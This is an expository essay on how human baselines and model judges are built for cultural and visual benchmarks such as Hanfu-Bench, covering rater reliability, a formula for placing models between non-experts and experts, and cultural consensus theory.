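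### Turning descriptions back into pictures

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, studied longer descriptions. A description that preserves what is distinctive about an object should produce a picture that resembles it, so they gave five models' descriptions of 374 of these objects to an image generator and had GPT-4.1-mini name the culture of the object in each resulting picture. They did the same with museum descriptions of 230 of the objects.

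GPT-4.1-mini named the recorded culture for 52% of the original photographs and for 55% to 59% of the pictures made from model descriptions. The researchers conclude that the models describe objects as more typical of their culture than they are. The increase could also arise because the models received catalogue information with the photographs, so their descriptions could contain facts not visible in the object. Among the 230 objects with museum texts, GPT-4.1-mini named the recorded culture for the generated picture but not for the photograph in 25 to 35 cases when the picture was made from a model description, and in 25 cases when it was made from a museum text. The claim that models exaggerate more than curators therefore rests on a difference of at most ten objects.

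The researchers also report that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the particular object in only 0.49% of the generated pictures, compared with 2.67% of the photographs, but these figures count every picture in which it claimed to know the object. Its answer matched the catalogue for three of the 374 photographs and one of the 1,821 generated pictures. Because it could hardly ever identify the object even from a photograph, it is a poor way to measure how much of the original a description preserves.

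A similar problem affects their comparison with curators' texts. Another model tried to name the object from each description. It gave a name for 33% of the museum texts and 8% to 13% of the model texts, but was right for only 9.6% of the museum texts, and for 5% to 8% of the model texts on the larger set of objects.

The individual examples are more convincing. In one, a model described a figure as facing the viewer, although readers saw it from behind. In another, a model described stone panels valued for their natural patterns as paintings in "ink on stone". Both descriptions would sound competent to a visitor who had not seen the object, and a score for naming the right culture would not reflect either error.

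### Judges that prefer the model's critique

Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, tested whether judges prefer text by models or by people. They used 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, each with three highly rated human critiques. For 100 of the photographs, four model judges saw a human critique and a model critique without knowing which was which, and chose the one more useful to the photographer. The table shows how often they chose the model's:

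| Critique by | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | Average | Average, shorter critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 94% | 86% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% | 92% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91% | 84% | 79% | 67% | 80% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 78% | 73% | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
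| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% | 34% | 29% |

For the strongest models, every judge preferred the model's critique, but for the two small models, the result depended almost entirely on the judge. GPT-4o was also the most lenient of eight judges that Yu, Wen and colleagues compared on art critiques. Its ratings averaged 4.52 out of 5, while Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 3.42.

The judges preferred the models' critiques partly because they were longer. The human critiques averaged 54 words, and the models' averaged 101 to 151. When the researchers asked the models for 30 to 60 words, the models' critiques won less often with nearly every judge, and Qwen3.5's average win rate fell from 75% to 58%.

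The judges agreed much more closely about how similar the critiques were. Their average ratings for 150 pairs ranged from 1.8 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "mostly different", and two human annotators averaged 2.6. At least 97% of the models' critiques discussed composition and more than 60% discussed mood, compared with 48% and 11% of the human critiques.

The models' critiques are not worse just because they differ in substance from the human ones, since two people may also say different things about the same photograph. On a measure of shared wording, the human critiques were barely more similar to each other than to the models' critiques. The preference result has a larger weakness, because the human annotators rated only similarity and no person confirmed that the models' critiques were more useful.

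The photographs do not require cultural knowledge, and the human critics were forum members, not specialists. The study therefore can't show whether a judge would prefer a model's text about a Ming scroll to a curator's. The risks it exposes still apply to such comparisons, especially that judges reward length and breadth and that results depend on the choice of judge. These risks matter most where the rubric rewards coverage, as it does in the art-critique framework. A judge that has a specialist's text for comparison can at least check facts, which the judges of the photo critiques could not do.

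### How many experts a rating needs

Model judges agree most with people when the rating scale is fairly concrete. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated answers to cultural questions. For answer quality, agreement between the models and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, but for two more subjective scales it was only 58% and 66% as high.

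Model judges also miss errors that depend on what something means to local people. In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from four countries marked errors in long model-written texts. One Indonesian example described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were confirmed errors. These texts had no pictures, but a model's description of a festival photograph can contain the same kind of mistake.

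Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. When pairs of experts rated the same art critiques, their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.54 for coverage and writing quality but only 0.35 for alignment, depth and accuracy, even though they could see the specialist's critique. Some of this disagreement is legitimate difference of opinion about what a painting means, and a single rating can't separate that from carelessness.

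Averaging more raters helps. If the ratings of one expert have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* experts has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one expert's reliability is 0.35, two experts together would reach 0.52, four 0.68 and eight 0.81. The calibration study had at most two experts per critique. Korean art in *VULCA-Bench* had one writer and one reviewer, barely more than the single captionist in the cartoon study.

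The calibration study has no expert baseline, because its experts rated only critiques by models, and adding more raters would not change that. If the experts had also rated critiques by other art historians, without knowing who wrote which, Gemini's 4.27 could be compared with an expert score. An art historian might have scored 4.9 on that scale, but 4.2 is also possible, because the raters agree so little and the rubric rewards breadth.

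## How the choice of human baseline changes the conclusion

Hanfu-Bench has scores from both non-experts and experts on the same questions, which makes it possible to calculate where a model stands between the two groups. Its position is

(model − non-expert) / (expert − non-expert)

A model's position is 0 if it scores the same as the non-experts and 1 if it scores the same as the experts. A negative position means the model scored below the non-experts. Correcting for guessing would not change the position, because the correction shifts and stretches all three scores in the same way.

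On single-image questions, GPT-4o scored 66.25%, the non-experts 57.92% and the experts 77.50%, so its position is 8.33 / 19.58 = 0.43. The scores that Zhou and colleagues report give these positions for all five models:

| | Single-image | Multi-image |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-vision (closed) | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 (open) | −0.28 | −1.96 |
| InternVL2.5 (open) | −0.37 | −1.48 |
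| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | −0.49 | −0.87 |

Whether Doubao outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with. It scores 10 to 12 points above the non-experts and about 8 points below the experts. Compared with the average of all six participants, which corresponds to a position of 0.5, it is roughly level, 2 points ahead on questions with a single image and less than half a point ahead on questions with several. GPT-4o also scores above the non-experts and below the experts, but compared with the average of all six, it is slightly behind on one kind of question and 7 points behind on the other.

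The position is much less exact than two decimals suggest, because each group had three people, and three others could easily have averaged five points more or less. On single images, GPT-4o's position would be 0.57 if the experts had averaged 72.5%, and 0.34 if they had averaged 82.5%. It would be 0.23 if the non-experts' average were five points higher, and 0.54 if it were five points lower. A position of 1 also depends on who counted as an expert. If a hypothetical dress historian scored 95% on the single-image questions, Doubao's position between the non-experts and the historian would be 0.33.

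The formula gives misleading results when the two groups score about the same. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models decided whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Online workers who said they were linguistics experts scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, more than 25 points above both groups, but the formula would put it at 25.5 / −0.5 = −51, far below the non-experts. If the upper group were instead the study's university students, who scored 80.8%, the model's position would be 2.2. The position is therefore worth reporting only next to the three raw scores, and only if the gap between the groups is clearly larger than its margin of error.

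### Audits of published baselines

Few benchmark papers give readers enough information to judge a human score. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines for large AI models against their own checklist, which they based on research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. Researchers can use the same checklist to plan a new baseline.

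Of the 101 papers on visual question answering that Kang and colleagues reviewed, 49 had a human baseline, but only one mentioned a time limit for participants and only one gave the screen resolution. Forty-seven gave a score, and 40 of these scores were above 70%. Some of the human tests may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers.

Research that uses people to grade model-written text has similar gaps. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and analysed more than 1,800 others with a language model's help. They report that the papers often omit details of the grading procedure.

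One remedy is to adopt reporting rules like those in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which call for the number and qualifications of participants, the resources they could use, and any important differences between their test and the model's. A report without a human baseline has to explain why a comparison would not be appropriate or feasible. Under these rules, the Hanfu-Bench paper would have to state that its participants, unlike the models, could learn from earlier questions.

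### Four ways of viewing the same pictures

Details that papers leave out can change a human score a lot. Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions about 960 pictures from ten general benchmarks. Participants saw each picture for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. Most participants chose between two options, but 33 answered 192 of the questions with the original two to five options.

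| Picture shown for | Question shown | 960 questions, two options | 192 questions, two options | Same 192, original options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | After the picture | 66.9% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| 80 ms | Before and after | 68.7% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Unlimited time | After the picture | 75.8% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited time | Before and after | 81.0% | 73.6% | 57.8% |

Of the 20 models, 13 beat the people in the first row, and six of those also beat the people in the last row. The other seven of the 13 count as better or worse than people depending on a detail that most papers do not report. The six that beat the people in both rows were Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two small Qwen2.5 models.

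Kang and colleagues recommend the conditions in the last row as the standard because they are closest to how models are tested, but they do not regard the resulting score as the limit of human ability. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong under these conditions. For the eleven strongest models, 76% of those questions came from three benchmarks that make up only 30% of the total. These benchmarks often test small details in large pictures, and the participants could not zoom in.

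None of the pictures requires cultural knowledge, and the online participants were all English speakers living in the United States, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to tests like Hanfu-Bench. Looking longer may help a viewer find a side fastening under an arm, but it won't help them work out which dynasty used it. For cultural questions, the equivalent of unlimited viewing time is probably access to a search engine or an illustrated guide, which could raise scores by more than 14 points. The rest of the advice still applies to cultural tests. People and models should get the same questions, options and scoring, and researchers should report the conditions.

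### Whether models and people miss the same questions

The experiment also includes a method that would be useful for cultural tests. Kang and colleagues counted the questions on which a model was right and most people were wrong, or the reverse. They then divided this number by the number expected if the model's errors fell at random. If the model gets a share *m* of the questions right and people get a share *h* right, the expected share of disagreements is

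m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

A ratio below 1 means that the model and the people tend to miss the same questions. SigLIP, a dual encoder, disagreed with the people who only glimpsed the pictures on about 370 of the 960 questions, compared with the roughly 430 disagreements that random errors would have produced.

Five of the six dual encoders made errors most like those of people who glimpsed the picture before reading the question. Of the 14 models that answer with a language model, eight made errors most like those of people who had the question in advance and unlimited time. Part of this difference is due to accuracy, since every dual encoder was less accurate than every other model. When Kang and colleagues compared 16 pairs of models on questions where both were equally accurate, the model that answers with a language model still erred most like people with the question in advance and unlimited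 time in only six pairs.

Even the closest match between a model and a human majority reached a kappa of only about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the other participants under the best viewing conditions. Telling 12 of the models to answer as a person would after a brief glimpse changed many of their answers but did not bring them closer to those of people who had glimpsed the pictures. Researchers therefore probably could not replace a non-expert baseline by asking a model to answer like someone who knows nothing about hanfu.

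GPT-4o and the non-experts scored nearly the same on the multi-image hanfu questions. According to the formula, GPT-4o and a typical non-expert would differ on about 45% of these questions, or 72 of 160, if their errors were unrelated. A much lower number would suggest that some questions are harder for both, and a higher one would suggest that the model and the people have different weaknesses.

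### Estimating knowledge without an answer key

Both baselines also depend on the answer key. When the hanfu experts disagreed with the annotators, either side could have been wrong. Anthropologists have long faced a similar problem when they ask villagers about plants or illnesses, because they usually have no key to check the answers against. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) addresses this with cultural consensus theory, which estimates how much each informant knows from how often informants agree with one another.

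In their model, an informant knows the answers to a share *D* of the questions, called the informant's competence, and guesses at random on the others. With *L* options per question, the expected accuracy is

D + (1 − D) / L

Two informants give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if neither knows it and both guess the same option. Adding up these cases gives the share of questions *m* on which their answers match:

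m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Solving for the product of the two competences gives

D₁D₂ = (Lm − 1) / (L − 1)

Suppose two people give the same answer to 70% of a set of four-option questions. Each person's competence is the probability that they know an answer rather than guess. The product of their competences is (4 × 0.70 − 1) / 3 = 0.60. If both know equally much, each has a competence of √0.60 ≈ 0.77 and an expected accuracy of 0.77 + 0.23 / 4 ≈ 83%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to any question.

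The match rate between two people gives only the product of their competences, but with a third person the researcher can estimate each competence separately. If informants 1 and 2 match on 79% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 58.75%, and 2 and 3 on 55%, the products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. If D₁ is informant 1's competence, then D₁² = 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so informant 1 has a competence of 0.9, informant 2 of 0.8 and informant 3 of 0.5. With more people, a computer finds the competences that best fit all the pairs. The researcher can then work out the most likely answer to each question by giving more weight to more competent informants. On a true/false question, if a person with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and one with 0.2 says "false", "true" has an 86% chance of being right.

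Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences it estimated from the students' agreement had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers, and it recovered the right answer to 39 questions. It missed only the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed. With only four of the students, it still got 37 answers right.

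The method could help explain the hanfu experts' errors. They scored 83.5% on the multi-image questions, which all had four options. If they either knew each answer or guessed, as the model assumes, two experts would have chosen the same answer on about 71% of the questions. If they had agreed on 85%, the model would imply an accuracy of 92%, which would suggest that the experts shared some answers that differ from the key. Higher agreement would not prove this, because people also agree more often when some questions are much easier than others. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with each other.

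### When a culture has one answer

Consensus theory works only if all the informants share one set of correct answers, and it includes a check for this. If they do, a single factor, the informants' competence, explains most of the pattern of agreement between them. If they don't, several factors of similar size appear, or some informants get negative competence scores.

When informants in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases, they largely agreed about which are contagious but not about which need cold medicine. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. For hot and cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no shared set of beliefs about hot and cold medicine. A benchmark that used the most common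 answer as its key for which illnesses need cold medicine would score models against a consensus that these informants did not have.

Researchers could run the same check on the Nigerian questions in CulturalVQA, where a Yoruba speaker and an Igbo speaker may use different correct names for one instrument. If the answers split into two groups, the benchmark needs two answer keys or a narrower question, such as "What do Yoruba speakers call this?" A few people are enough for such a question. According to Romney and colleagues, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 can settle at least 95% of a set of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence.

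People can also agree on a wrong answer when the answer does not depend on what they think. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had 15 experts predict the winners of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and measures which does better. The experts agreed well with each other (kappa 0.53). Consensus theory would estimate their accuracy at about 86%, assuming they chose each version about equally often, but it was 48.5%, no better than guessing. They had all learned the same mistaken ideas about what works.

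The people who use a Nigerian drum determine its name, so their agreement settles what it is called. The date of a robe is a historical fact, so enthusiasts can agree on it and still be wrong. Hanfu-Bench falls between these cases because its task is to identify which period's style a modern garment follows.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to language models and to World Values Survey respondents from ten countries. In some subject areas the models had higher competence than people. The researchers warn that this means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's, not that the models knew the culture better. The match between the models' shared answer and the human one also varied widely by subject. In the more ethnically mixed countries, it was 100% for religious values and 28% for economic values.

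They also found that models often agreed with each other more than people in a country did. This is partly due to the design, since the 60 sets of model answers came from ten models given six prompts each, and one model's answers to different prompts are not independent. But the finding is also consistent with a risk for benchmarks that use the majority view as the answer key. A model that always gives the typical answer can outscore a person from a minority who answers correctly about their own community.

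### Choices that move a baseline

Even with a sound answer key and the right group of people, researchers have to decide how to turn many people's answers into one score. In Hartmann's study, Kimi K3's 94.5% beat the average of the better half of the annotators (78.5%) and the majority vote (86.2%), but not the best annotator's score (95.7%). The best annotator's score is probably a little lucky, since each person judged only 48 comments and this score was the highest of 73. Kimi K3's score also reflects some luck, since it was the best of more than 40 configurations, though Kimi K3 judged more comments.

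A majority vote can raise the baseline considerably without any change in what people know. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. When people share the same mistakes, voting helps little. The majority of the 15 experts in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* got 24 of 50 predictions right. With *n* people whose judgements have a correlation of *r*, the number of independent judgements is effectively

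n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the 15 experts, whose correlation was 0.54, this is 1.8.

Using the best attempt also raises the baseline, and raises it more when more people try. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt. If experts' scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two is on average almost 6 points above the mean, and the best of three more than 8. With the same spread, using the best of three on Hanfu-Bench would lower Doubao's single-image position from 0.62 to about 0.43.

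*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) sets the human score for each problem at the 80th percentile of 20 online participants, a compromise between the average and the best. The paper's stated reason is that low scores often reflected a lack of effort. This is a sensible correction for careless answers, but the resulting baseline may not match any real person's performance. If a problem is scored only as right or wrong, the baseline counts it as solved whenever at least five of the 20 people solve it, even if they are different people each time.

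Effort also depends on recruitment and pay. Hartmann's students scored about 12 points higher than the online workers on the same task. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, included dummy questions that told people which answer to choose, and dropped everyone who failed them. Kang and colleagues paid $14 an hour and rejected sessions that took longer than 140 minutes. Experts may also need time to prepare. *TasteVal* paid each of its experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and most hanfu enthusiasts would do better on an obscure type of collar after an afternoon with a good reference book.

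A study can also vary how much information people get. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, had human experts answer every question twice, first from their own knowledge and then with background information that the models also received in one of their tests. The difference between the two scores shows how much the information helped. Hanfu-Bench could do the same by testing people with and without its annotators' illustrated guide. If the guide let non-experts catch up with the experts, the test would mostly be measuring vocabulary.

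People who have worked on a test know its conventions and often its answers, so their scores can be too high. *SciPredict* recruited its human test-takers separately from the experts who built the benchmark, and gave them questions in their own subfields. *GAIN* excluded the 3 people who checked its questions from its human baseline. *Hanfu-Bench* used different people as annotators and test-takers, while the Chinese food and heritage tests used their own co-authors as test-takers.

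The choice between insiders and outsiders can matter more than any of these. On the Korean questions, it changed the human score by 33 points. If the position formula uses Koreans as the experts and Americans as the non-experts, GPT-4-Turbo scores about 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus about 0.7. These values are rough because the models answered the whole set, while the people answered only 50 questions.

### Which baseline fits which claim

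Benchmark creators can fairly reply that they included a human score only to show that people can solve the tasks. A few careful people, with as much time and help as they like, are enough for that purpose. Kang and colleagues accept this defence for the published scores that they could not reproduce. It no longer holds once a paper compares the human score with the models' scores and describes the difference as a gap in ability, as the abstract of Hanfu-Bench does. Labelling a score as a check on the questions would be easy and would prevent the confusion.

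For a claim that a model is useful for everyday questions, such as a tourist's question about a robe in a shop window, the relevant comparison is with non-experts. They should resemble the likely users and have the same tools, which today include a phone with a search engine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults, which would suit a general assistant but not an app for visitors to Xi'an. Beating non-experts is also not enough to make a model useful. GPT-4o got a third of the single-image hanfu questions wrong, and while people usually know when they are guessing, someone who reads a model's confident answer may not realize it could be wrong.

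A good non-expert baseline is inexpensive. At 30 seconds per question, 160 questions take 80 minutes, so paying 30 people $14 an hour would cost about $560. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average would be 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 points for three people.

To support a claim that a model serves a particular community, researchers should compare it with people from that community, and a country is often too broad a group. For questions about Sichuan food, the right comparison is people from Sichuan, and researchers should first check that these people agree with one another. An average across many tasks can hide a model's weakness on culture-specific ones. *HUME*, by El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, compared people with models that sort and match texts by meaning. The best model averaged 80.1% over 16 datasets and people averaged 77.6%,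 but people did better on the tasks that were not in English or depended on cultural nuance.

For museum or scholarly work, the model has to be compared with specialists in the exact subject, because it would do or check their work. They should have the same photographs as the model and enough time to consult their usual reference books, as they would when dating a robe. Each specialist's score should be reported separately, so that beating a generalist is not mistaken for beating the leading scholar of Ming dress. The three people "familiar with Hanfu" do not meet this standard, so a position of 1 on Hanfu-Bench would support the claim that a model matches hobbyists but would not show how it compares with curators.
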